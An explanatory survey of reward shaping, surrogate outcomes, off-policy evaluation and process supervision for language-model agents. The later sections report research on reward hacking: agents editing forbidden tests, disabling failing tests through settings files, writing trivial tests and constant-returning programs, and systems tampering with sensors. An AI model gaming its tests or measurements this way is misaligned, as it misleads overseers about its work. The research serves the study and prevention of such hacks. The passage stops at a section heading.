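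Q-values don't have this property, although they contain the same information about which action is best in a given state. Jia and colleagues construct a task with two steps. The first step earns nothing and leads to state b or state c. In b, the second step earns 1 or 0, depending on the action, and in c it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy μ goes to b and takes the worse action wherever it ends up. From the start, its Q-values are 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c. The table shows the totals for an agent that takes the better action on the second step:

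| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes through c and loses a third of the reward it could have had. Each Q-value includes all the reward still to come, so adding Q-values counts the same reward several times. The advantages add up to the true reward in both rows because J(μ) is 0 here.

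This matters for the many process reward models whose scores estimate the chance of success from each step. If a training algorithm adds these scores up, an agent that holds its chance of success at 70% collects 14 points over 20 turns and 42 over 60, so it gains by prolonging the attempt. Rewarding the change in the estimate from one turn to the next removes this incentive. However, the problem arises only when the scores are added. Q-values are correct in the policy-gradient formula, which multiplies each action's update by that action's Q-value only once, under the current policy. They are also safe for ranking finished answers, as long as the ranking doesn't add them up over answers of different lengths.

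In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues use advantages as progress rewards for language models. According to Jia and colleagues, the method estimates each step's advantage from continuations sampled from a policy μ and trains a reward model to predict these estimates. A policy-gradient algorithm then trains the agent on the reward model's scores. A step earns credit if it makes μ more likely to succeed, which is a precise version of the usual meaning of progress.

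The theorem allows any μ, but some choices are useless in practice. If μ fails from almost every state, its success rate stays near 0 until the final step, and the scores add nothing to the final outcome. If μ can recover from almost any mistake, a bad edit barely lowers μ's success rate, so it gets almost no penalty. The most informative μ succeeds from some intermediate states and fails from others.

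A learned reward model also gets the advantages slightly wrong, which makes replacing the reward with them riskier than adding a shaping bonus. Errors in Φ can't change the best policy, because the bonuses cancel whatever the potentials are, but errors in estimated advantages may not cancel. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the training algorithm's own shortfall plus a term proportional to the number of steps. That term also grows with the average error of the estimates and with how rarely the data used to measure this error contain the states and actions that a policy might reach. If the model overrates a harmless loop by 0.01 per turn, the theory doesn't rule out an agent staying in it for 60 turns and collecting 0.6. It is safer to have the model predict the value of each state and to calculate the rewards as differences between its predictions. Bahrpeyma sums up this idea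 as "learn the potential, not the reward" and finds it in several methods.

### Redistributing the outcome

A related family of methods keeps the total reward of each attempt the same and changes only when the agent receives it. Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent versions have the same best policies. Bahrpeyma calls the general approach reward redistribution and distinguishes it from relabelling, which scores an attempt as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal and so doesn't preserve the return.

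The best-known example is RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018 for tasks with long delays. They train a recurrent network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict an attempt's final return from what has happened so far. Each step's reward is the change it causes in that prediction. If the predictions match the true chances of success, the rewards for the attempt with the bad edit on turn 12 equal its undiscounted TD errors of −0.05, −0.60 and −0.10. These sum to −0.75. Adding the starting prediction of 0.75, which is the same for every attempt at the bug, gives the true outcome of 0.

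These rewards match those from potential-based shaping when γ = 1, the prediction is used as the potential, and the potential is 0 at the end. Redistribution therefore preserves the best policy, provided that the last step makes up the difference between the final prediction and the actual outcome. This holds even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions can penalize the wrong turns.

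A redistribution can also come from the Bellman equation. When actions have deterministic effects, the best achievable values satisfy

R(τ) = Σ [ Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_{t+1}) ]

for every trajectory τ, where R(τ) is its total reward. Chen and colleagues, in their work on learning from outcomes, use this to turn any candidate value function into a prediction of the total. Their simpler algorithm can therefore test value functions directly against observed outcomes, and each term in the sum is an estimate of the reward for one step.

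### What shaping does for learning

None of these guarantees means that an agent will learn faster. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether shaping preserves the solution from whether it makes the solution easier to find, and reports that theory has much less to offer on the second question. In the secret-code task described earlier, the best policy is the same whether the agent receives step rewards or only their total, but the number of attempts it needs to learn that policy differs vastly.

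Ng and colleagues suggested choosing a potential close to V*, the value of each state under the best policy. If Φ equals V*, the best action in every state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose well without looking ahead. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) objects that an agent doesn't know in advance which actions have a value of 0, so it isn't obvious why this should make learning easier. A designer who knew V* would also have little left to learn. In practice the potential is a rough guess. For a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step costs 1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a second grid, in which the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on the number of flags left.

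For simple algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as starting with better Q-values. Bahrpeyma describes Eric Wiewiora's 2003 proof that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ(s) instead of 0. The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Training gradually replaces the initial values with estimates learned from experience. This equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

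How much safe shaping can help a language-model agent depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Suppose every attempt at a bug fails, the critic still predicts 0 everywhere, and γ = 1. If the algorithm uses the full return (λ = 1), a step taken in state s gets a credit of −Φ(s). This depends only on the state, so over many attempts it favours no action over another. With one-step targets (λ = 0), the same step gets Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent learns to prefer actions that raise the potential. Safe shaping can therefore guide an agent that has never succeeded, but only if the algorithm assigns credit over short stretches of the trajectory.

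With full returns, shaping can still reduce noise. Suppose the agent succeeds from some state 70% of the time. Without shaping, the return from that state is 1 or 0, and its average square is 0.70. This average roughly determines how noisy the update is. A potential of 0.7 changes the return to +0.3 or −0.7 and lowers the average square to 0.21, while a badly wrong potential of 2 raises it to 1.9. The best policy and the average update are the same in all three cases, but with the potential of 2 the agent needs far more attempts to average out the noise.

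Common training tricks can also break the guarantee. When GRPO uses step scores, it subtracts the group's mean score from each one and then adds up the results. If the mean is 0.01, an attempt loses 0.01 per turn before rescaling, so the totals of attempts of different lengths no longer change by the same amount. An engineer might also set negative scores to 0 to keep training stable. This is worse, because it restores the bonus that made the bicycle go round in circles.

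The evidence that shaping guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged speeds up learning comes mostly from small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning were typically limited to grid worlds and other systems with few dimensions. Most of the successes in robotics used simpler bonuses without that guarantee. Engineers seem to have accepted the risk of changing the goal to get a helpful signal, and to have relied on watching the robot to see whether the goal had changed.

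## Predicting long-run value from short-run measures

Safe shaping preserves the goal of training, but it doesn't measure how good the trained agent is. Final results do, but they can be slow or expensive to collect. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because a drug trial that counts deaths can take years. They often measure something earlier, such as tumour size, and call it a surrogate. Statisticians treat a surrogate as a predictor of the long-run outcome. Anyone who relies on a surrogate, or on a process reward model's scores, has to state how it is linked to that outcome and test the link.

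### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a surrogate can replace the outcome in a trial. Let W be the treatment (1 for the new one, 0 for the old), S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The criterion is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

If we know a patient's surrogate S, also knowing which treatment they received must not improve our prediction of the outcome Y. This condition is much stronger than a correlation between S and Y, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to show up in S.

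One measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a single prediction, which also uses facts X recorded before the treatment:

index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Athey and colleagues' method needs two data sets. Historical records contain surrogates and outcomes, which are enough to fit the index. A new experiment contains treatments and surrogates, but not yet outcomes. The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the untreated group's average from the treated group's. The difference equals the effect on the outcome under three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatments at random, at least among people with the same X; Prentice's criterion must hold; and the surrogates must predict the outcome in the same way in both data sets, which they call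 comparability.

Suppose an engineer changes the repair agent's prompt and records only whether the agent has reproduced the bug by turn 10. In the old logs, 80% of the attempts that had reproduced the bug by then went on to pass the tests, compared with 30% of the others. The new prompt raises the share of attempts that reproduce the bug from 50% to 70%. The average index, which is the predicted pass rate, therefore rises from 0.55 to 0.65, a gain of 10 percentage points.

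Suppose the new prompt also makes the agent write longer messages, which leave less room for the repair. This lowers the chance of passing by 8 points, whether or not the agent has reproduced the bug. The true success rate is then 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.57, a gain of only 2 points. More data on the same surrogate wouldn't correct the prediction, because the surrogate doesn't capture the effect of the longer messages.

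Athey and colleagues derive the size of this error. Let ρ(S) be the share of participants with surrogate value S who received the treatment, and ρ the share overall. Without covariates, and if comparability holds, the true effect minus the estimate is

E[ D(S) × ρ(S)(1−ρ(S)) / (ρ(1−ρ)) ]

where D(S) is the difference in expected outcome between treated and untreated participants who have the same S. The fraction is 1 if the surrogates carry no information about who received the treatment, and close to 0 if they almost give it away. With equal groups it averages 0.96 in the prompt example, so the index is 7.7 points too high. But comparability here means that the historical attempts mix both prompts in the same way as the experiment. Logs that come from the old prompt alone miss the full 8 points.

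Nobody can test Prentice's criterion with these two data sets, because neither contains both treatments and outcomes. Athey and colleagues instead tried the method on a trial that had already finished. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to a programme that helped them find work. Over the next 36 quarters, it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later results and fitted the index to 13,725 people at three other sites. The table shows the effect they would have estimated, in percentage points:

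| Quarters observed | Short-run effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so its first 18 months made it look almost twice as good as it was. The index accounted for the fading, but only with more than a year of data. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that from waiting to measure the long-run outcome, because the index leaves out variation that the surrogates can't predict. The result of a pass-or-fail test at the end of a repair contains a lot of such variation.

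This precision depends on the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, Athey and colleagues found no sign that the treatment affected the long-run outcome other than through them. Comparability failed by a small but statistically significant margin. Without Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Debra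 Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average follow-up of about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but apparently also made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely. Patients with equally steady heartbeats therefore had different risks depending on whether they took the drug, which violates Prentice's criterion.

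The paradox can also arise when a treatment acts only through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen at a streaming service. Suppose half of the subscribers are loyal and the other half are close to cancelling. After a redesign, the loyal ones watch 12 hours a week instead of 10, and 95% of them renew, as before. The others watch 1.5 hours instead of 2, and their renewal rate falls from 60% to 55%. Average viewing rises from 6 hours to 6.75, but the overall renewal rate falls from 77.5% to 75%. An analyst who used the old relationship between viewing and renewal would have predicted a rise of about 3 points.

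The analyst wrongly treats the whole correlation as an effect of viewing, when loyalty raises both viewing and renewals. Task difficulty similarly affects an agent's logs. Easy bugs are easy to reproduce and fix, so part of the gap between 80% and 30% in the prompt example probably comes from the bugs' difficulty. If so, getting the agent to reproduce more of the hard bugs would help less than the index predicts.

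A company that has run many experiments can instead learn the link from those, by checking whether the changes that raised average viewing also raised renewals. Random assignment gives every group roughly the same mix of subscribers, but in small experiments one group may happen to contain more loyal subscribers, which raises both its viewing and its renewals. Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by taking the viewing figures from one part of each group and the renewals from another. Their method still assumes that differences in how viewing affects people average out, which they don't in the example above.

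### How often short-run results mislead

Reversals seem to be uncommon on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts didn't consider reversals a common problem. In one analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

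The exceptions mostly involve content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to raise revenue. For example, for a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, including the one that demotes clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the long-run measure itself observed over a short period. They tended to distrust elaborate indices that nobody could explain to decision-makers. But they mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision, which is an easier test than whether it got the size of the effect right. In Riverside, the short-run effect had the right sign from the first quarter but was still nearly double the true effect after six quarters.

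An index can be good enough for choosing a policy even if its estimates are somewhat inaccurate. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, some of whom received a discount for eight weeks. The researchers predicted each subscriber's long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading, then used the predictions to learn a rule for who should get the discount. The rule performed better than one learned from short-run proxies and about as well as one learned from actual long-run revenue, with no statistically detectable difference between the latter two.

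These results apply only partly to agents. Researchers can measure time spent on a website this week and use it to predict the same quantity next year. This doesn't work for an agent's repair that is judged by whether it passes the tests, because a half-finished repair has no partial pass to measure. An engineer has to find a different measure and show that it predicts the final result.

### Policies that keep acting

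A job-search programme can end before anyone measures the surrogate, but a new agent is a treatment that continues until the last turn. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that when a treatment continues past the measurement, a surrogate index estimates the effect the treatment would have if it stopped then. For the repair agent, an index based on the first 10 turns and on old logs predicts what would happen if the new agent worked for 10 turns and the old one then took over.

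In the worst case, no early measure helps predict long-run value. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes two policies that pass through the same states until the last step, where one earns a reward of 100 and the other 0. For instance, two repair agents might write the same patch, but one undoes it just before submitting, so nobody could tell them apart without watching the whole attempt.

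Predicting the value of a continuing policy therefore requires an assumption about how it will go on. Applied to policies, the usual surrogate assumption would say that after the first h steps, every policy has the same expected future reward. Nam and colleagues require this only of the old policy and the particular new one:

E_new[ rewards after step h | first h steps ] = E_old[ rewards after step h | first h steps ]

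After step h, the two policies may act differently as long as they earn the same reward on average. Any advantage of the new policy must then show in the state it has reached by step h. The method fits a model that predicts an old trajectory's return from its first h steps, then averages the model's predictions over short runs of the new policy.

Nam and colleagues tested this in two medical simulators where the assumption probably doesn't hold exactly. In a 200-step simulation of HIV treatment, the old policy was worth 337.0 and the new one 404.9, a difference of 68. After 10 steps of the new policy, the four versions of the method had errors of 68 to 72, at least as large as the difference between the policies. After 20 steps, the best version had an error of 51. After 50 steps, assuming that the latest reward would continue gave an error of 32, lower than any of the four versions. The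 paper calls these squared errors, but they appear to be plain errors, because forecasts of almost no reward have errors of about 404, close to the new policy's full value.

The paper's method did much better in a 20-step simulation of sepsis, where its errors after two steps were 0.03 to 0.04 and the policies' values differed by 0.17. The paper also reports p-values below one in a million for the differences between the new and old policies. However, those tests treat predicted returns as observed returns, so they ignore any error in the predictions.

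A predictor can also fail if the historical data cover too narrow a range. Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024), in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*, used the first five cycles of a battery's life to predict whether it would last for more than 550. A classifier trained on 41 batteries was right 86.7% of the time. After they removed the batteries that had lasted 700 cycles or more from the training data, its accuracy fell to 26.5%, worse than guessing. A second method, which models how a battery's discharge changes and adjusts the model to each new charging policy, was right 74.6% of the time with either training set. Logs from a weak agent similarly contain few long attempts that succeeded, so a predictor trained on them could badly misjudge a stronger agent.

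Tran and colleagues use no historical data. They learn a Q-function from single transitions in the short experiment and use it to project forward, assuming that the recorded state contains everything relevant and that the environment keeps responding in the same way. In a simulated streaming service, two periods of data were enough for this method to match the true effect of treatments of any length, while a surrogate index with the same data gave the same estimate for every length. But when they hid a variable that influenced the state, the method's estimates became severely biased. A language-model agent sees only part of its environment, so hidden variables are likely.

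### Evaluating a new policy from old trajectories

Sometimes the new agent hasn't run at all, perhaps because its mistakes would be costly, and an engineer has only the old agent's complete trajectories. Estimating a policy's value from another policy's trajectories is called off-policy evaluation. The classic method gives each old trajectory τ a weight equal to how much more likely the new policy was to produce it:

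w(τ) = Π π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)

J(π_new) = E_old[ w(τ) R(τ) ]

Here h_t is the history before action a_t, and R(τ) is the trajectory's return. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the estimate doesn't require knowing them. Suppose the old policy takes each route half the time at the fork between the two repair routes, and the new one always takes route B. Attempts by route B get weight 2 and attempts by route A get weight 0, so the weighted average is route B's success rate.

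With more steps, the weights multiply and a few trajectories come to dominate the average. Suppose every step offers two actions, which the old policy picks equally often and the new one picks 60% and 40% of the time. Each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. Dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight gives the effective sample size, roughly how many trajectories from the new policy itself would be equally informative. For 1,000 old trajectories it is:

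| Steps | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 20 | 456 |
| 60 | 95 |
| 200 | less than 1 |

Even a small difference between the policies therefore makes the old data almost worthless over 200 steps.

The weights were also unreliable for single replies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five configurations of chat models on 4,961 prompts. One configuration used the same model and prompt that had produced the logged replies, so every weight should have been 1. Its effective sample size was only 26% of the actual number because the token probabilities obtained were inaccurate. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

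Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a lack of coverage. For each new model, they identified the kind of reply that makes up 90% of its output. When the new model really differed from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were of that kind. Smoothing the weights can't supply the missing replies, and the problem gets exponentially worse as the text gets longer.

### Combining a value model with observed outcomes

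The alternative to weighting is to predict the new policy's return with a model, which is less noisy but inherits the model's mistakes. A doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weighted old outcomes to correct it:

estimate = average prediction for the new policy + average of w × (observed return − prediction) over the old data

Suppose the model predicts that route B passes 70% of the time, when the true rate is 80%. Of 100 old attempts, 50 took route B, and 40 of those passed, compared with the 35 the model predicted. With a weight of 2, the correction is 2 × (40 − 35)/100 = 0.10, which raises the estimate from 0.70 to 0.80. If the model had predicted 80%, the correction would have been 0 with any weight.

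The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the weights are right. If both are wrong, the error is the model's prediction error times the relative error in the weight, averaged over the new policy's trajectories. If the weight is 1.5 instead of 2 (25% too low), the estimate for route B is 0.775, so a 10-point error in the model leaves a 2.5-point error in the estimate.

Nam and colleagues compared a plain prediction model with a doubly robust version in a small artificial task, using 5,000 old trajectories and 100 short new ones. When they deliberately gave the prediction model the wrong form, its mean squared error was 0.914, compared with 0.008 for the doubly robust version. When both the prediction model and the weights were correct, the plain model did slightly better, at 0.002 against 0.008, because the correction adds noise. In their main method, the weights cover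 only the first h steps, so they grow much less than weights for whole trajectories.

### Simulating the environment

Another approach is to build a world model, which predicts how the environment responds, and let the new agent act inside it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains one on logged trajectories. The agent reads a simulated observation and chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and a separate component predicts the reward. The average simulated return estimates the agent's value. This method doesn't require the old agents' action probabilities, which helps when the logs come from an unrecorded mixture of models and prompts.

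When a simulator writes an observation token by token, an early mistake can cause more mistakes later in the same observation. Liu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines the whole observation at once, though errors can still carry over from one turn to the next. They report accurate rankings of agents on several multi-turn tasks.

The simulator could show the new agent the situations it handles most confidently more often than they would really occur, because the method steers each simulated observation towards futures in which that agent's own actions are likely. In a real environment, the response to a command depends on the command and what came before, not on which agent issued it. The steering arises because the method leaves out the old agents' probabilities. With exact importance weights, the steering term would always equal 1 and have no effect.

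### Calibrating a model judge

Judging a new agent's work often takes more resources than running the agent. Many developers use a language model as the judge, so its score is a surrogate for the verdict they want. Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting that verdict for a small sample of replies and fitting a curve, f, that translates judge scores into expected verdicts. They then apply the curve to all the other replies. The curve can also account for a reply's length, since judges often favour long replies regardless of quality.

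A curve fitted to one model's replies may not suit another's. For each new model, they therefore collect some 50 to 200 more verdicts and test whether

E_new[ Y − f(S, X) ] = 0

where S is the judge's score, Y the expensive verdict and X the reply's length. This is a weaker condition than Prentice's criterion, because errors in opposite directions may cancel, but it is enough for an unbiased average and anyone can check it. How small an error the test can detect depends on the sample. If verdicts typically differ from the curve by 0.2, then 100 of them give a standard error of 0.02, so the test would easily detect an error of 0.3 but probably not one of 0.02.

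The experiment used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as the expensive verdicts. With GPT-5 scoring 5% of replies, the method ranked 99% of model pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. The average across all sample sizes and settings was 94%. The usual 95% confidence intervals, calculated from raw judge scores, never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After calibration, intervals that also accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time.

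The test also flagged a model that the researchers had instructed to be unhelpful. The curve overrated this model's replies by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it worked for the other three new configurations. A doubly robust version ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, no better than the 94.4% for the calibrated scores alone, because the importance weights added little but noise.

The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores for single replies, but not that either model's scores predict whether users benefit. For a repair agent, a maintainer's decision to accept the patch could take the place of the expensive model's scores. The same test would then show whether a judge calibrated on one agent's patches overrates another's.

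### Randomising inside a trajectory

The best way to measure a step's effect on the final outcome is to vary the step at random. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Intervene* by randomizing reviews of an agent's tool calls. The agent handled customers' orders in the retail version of τ-bench. Each time it proposed a tool call, a virtual coin toss determined whether the call went ahead directly or a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The attempt then continued to the end, and the benchmark recorded whether it succeeded.

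For a history h, the effect of a review is

b(h) = E[ Y | h, review now ] − E[ Y | h, no review now ]

with later reviews still decided at random. This is a difference between two Q-values, measured on the real outcome. Confounding by the difficulty of the task is not a problem, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the task. The researchers also know that its probability is exactly one half, so their doubly robust estimate stays unbiased even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong.

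Evaluating a whole policy this way is difficult over long horizons. If an attempt contains 20 tool calls, only about one in a million random attempts would contain no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model of how each review changes the outcome and use it to calculate the value of policies such as "review every cancellation". This requires the model to have the right form. To check it, they used the model to estimate the gains of nine policies over never reviewing, based on 2,280 randomised attempts, and then ran each policy directly for 456 attempts. All the estimated gains were positive by both methods, and for eight of the nine policies the direct result lay inside the model's 95% interval.

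The effect of review varied a lot between kinds of step. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing all of GPT-5 nano's calls concerning time and calculations raised the final score by 1.8 points, with an interval that included 0. Reviewing only the calls that constructed a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6.

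The same design can measure harm. In a set of coding problems, some of which had contradictory tests, the researchers randomly gave an agent feedback that encouraged it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The feedback raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, with one attempt left. The effect was also larger when the code already passed at least 80% of the tests (5.7 points) than when it passed fewer than half (0.3 points).

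The ToolSandbox experiment covered 49 groups of tool calls, and its intervals don't account for that many comparisons, so two or three groups could appear to matter by chance even if reviews did nothing. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising results in separate trials whose comparisons are fixed in advance.

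## Rewarding approved steps instead of outcomes

The randomised reviews, like most of the methods before them, judge a step by its effect on the measured outcome. Some AI safety researchers argue against training agents this way on long tasks, because an agent can also raise a measured outcome by interfering with the measurement. They would instead reward a step if an overseer expects it to help, regardless of how it turns out.

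### The argument for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for supervising the steps a system takes instead of its final results. An outcome-based system adjusts all its parts together to improve a final result, while a process-based system divides the task into pieces that people understand and supervise. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, although they had never seen a similar telescope succeed.

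An AI system that advises a business could learn from the company's later returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. It could instead learn from a supervisor who judges each decision before its results are known, possibly using other AI tools to examine it.

Ought gives two reasons for preferring supervision in advance. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome arrives too late to train on. When outcomes are available, measures of them don't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A capable enough system will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the job.

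Ought concedes that training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and that systems trained this way displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. The argument for rewarding approved steps is therefore weak where success can be measured reliably and quickly. It is stronger for a repair agent that can edit its own tests, because passing them is then a less reliable measure of success.

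Scoring steps doesn't provide this protection by itself. If the training algorithm adds up the scores, an agent can gain from a step that scores slightly worse now but makes later scores easier to earn. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in an interview (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*) that some people once used "process supervision" to mean training each step separately. It now typically means rewarding individual steps but still optimising the sum of the rewards.

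### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, an agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as telling a user what the user wants to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return through two or more steps, all of which are needed and none of which is enough alone. For example, a repair agent might change a settings file so that the failing tests no longer run, and later earn the reward by submitting a patch that doesn't work.

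A step here ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could take into account. Farquhar and colleagues expect hacks that span several steps to be harder to detect, partly because there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions. An early step can also disable the check on a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no human has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward, which they can do only if someone notices the hack.

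### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action

π(s) = argmax over a of [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ]

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the environment and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The formula includes no later rewards, so γ is 0. Engineers can split each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

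Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in a blog post, also called *MONA*, that foresight in ordinary reinforcement learning comes from optimisation. The algorithm credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whether or not anyone understands the connection. In MONA, foresight comes only from the overseer's approval, so training favours long-term plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the overseer gives 0.5 for investigating a bug and 0.4 for changing the settings file, because the change seems a little odd. The later reward averages 0.7 after an investigation and 1 after the change of settings. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the overseer's score, so it favours changing the settings, with a total of 1.4 against 1.2. MONA uses only the overseer's score and so favours investigating. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack, as long as the hack's first step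 looks slightly worse than honest work.

Rewarding approved steps is a form of reward shaping, but it has a different purpose from potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy under the measured reward. If the measured reward has a loophole, that policy may be one that exploits it.

An agent with γ = 0 can still act well over a long task. If the approval r_A equals the expected value of the next state under some reference policy μ, then r_I + r_A is the action value Q_μ(s, a). Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as μ from every state, and that it is optimal if μ is. MONA never adds these Q-values up across steps, so it avoids the double counting that makes them unsafe as step rewards. How far ahead the agent effectively plans therefore depends on how good the overseer's judgement is.

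### Which events the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, and marks the rewards that count towards the agent's objective. An agent has a control incentive over an event if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to one of those rewards.

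In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later ones. Every state produces a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. In MONA, only the current reward and the current approval count. The agent has a control incentive over these two and the immediate state they depend on, but over nothing later, because later events cannot affect the current approval.

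The approval therefore must not depend on what happens after the step. If the overseer waits for the result before approving, the diagram gains an arrow from later events to the approval, and the proof no longer works.

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to make its action look good to the overseer. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and a trained model might pursue a hack for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that has acquired a "character" with goals of its own. MONA would also teach a harmful plan if every step of it happened to look best to the overseer.

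### The test-writing experiment

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues built a two-step programming task. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads a problem and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, which earns a reward equal to the share of those tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. A fixed language model scores each test, giving full marks if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, and 0.3 if only one of these is true. The instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the whole problem.

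The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They trained ten agents with each method on identical rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agents with ordinary training typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, one agent tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, these agents wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Agents with ordinary training earned a higher measured reward, but MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests.

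The experiment's scoring encouraged this hack. Returning the list unsorted saves eight characters, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016. The penalty on a typical program was between 0.2 and 1, so brevity could matter almost as much as passing the tests. The score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The result therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a multi-step hack and that MONA can prevent it, but not how often such hacks arise. The researchers also expected ordinary training to teach bidders to collude in an auction game, which they left out of their main results. The bidders tried colluding but settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA, so there was no hack to prevent.

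Filan asks why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replies that training gave them no incentive to, and that the scoring model probably scored more thorough tests higher even without instructions to do so. The researchers didn't try rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, the result would have depended on which kind the agent tended to write before training.

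### The camera experiment

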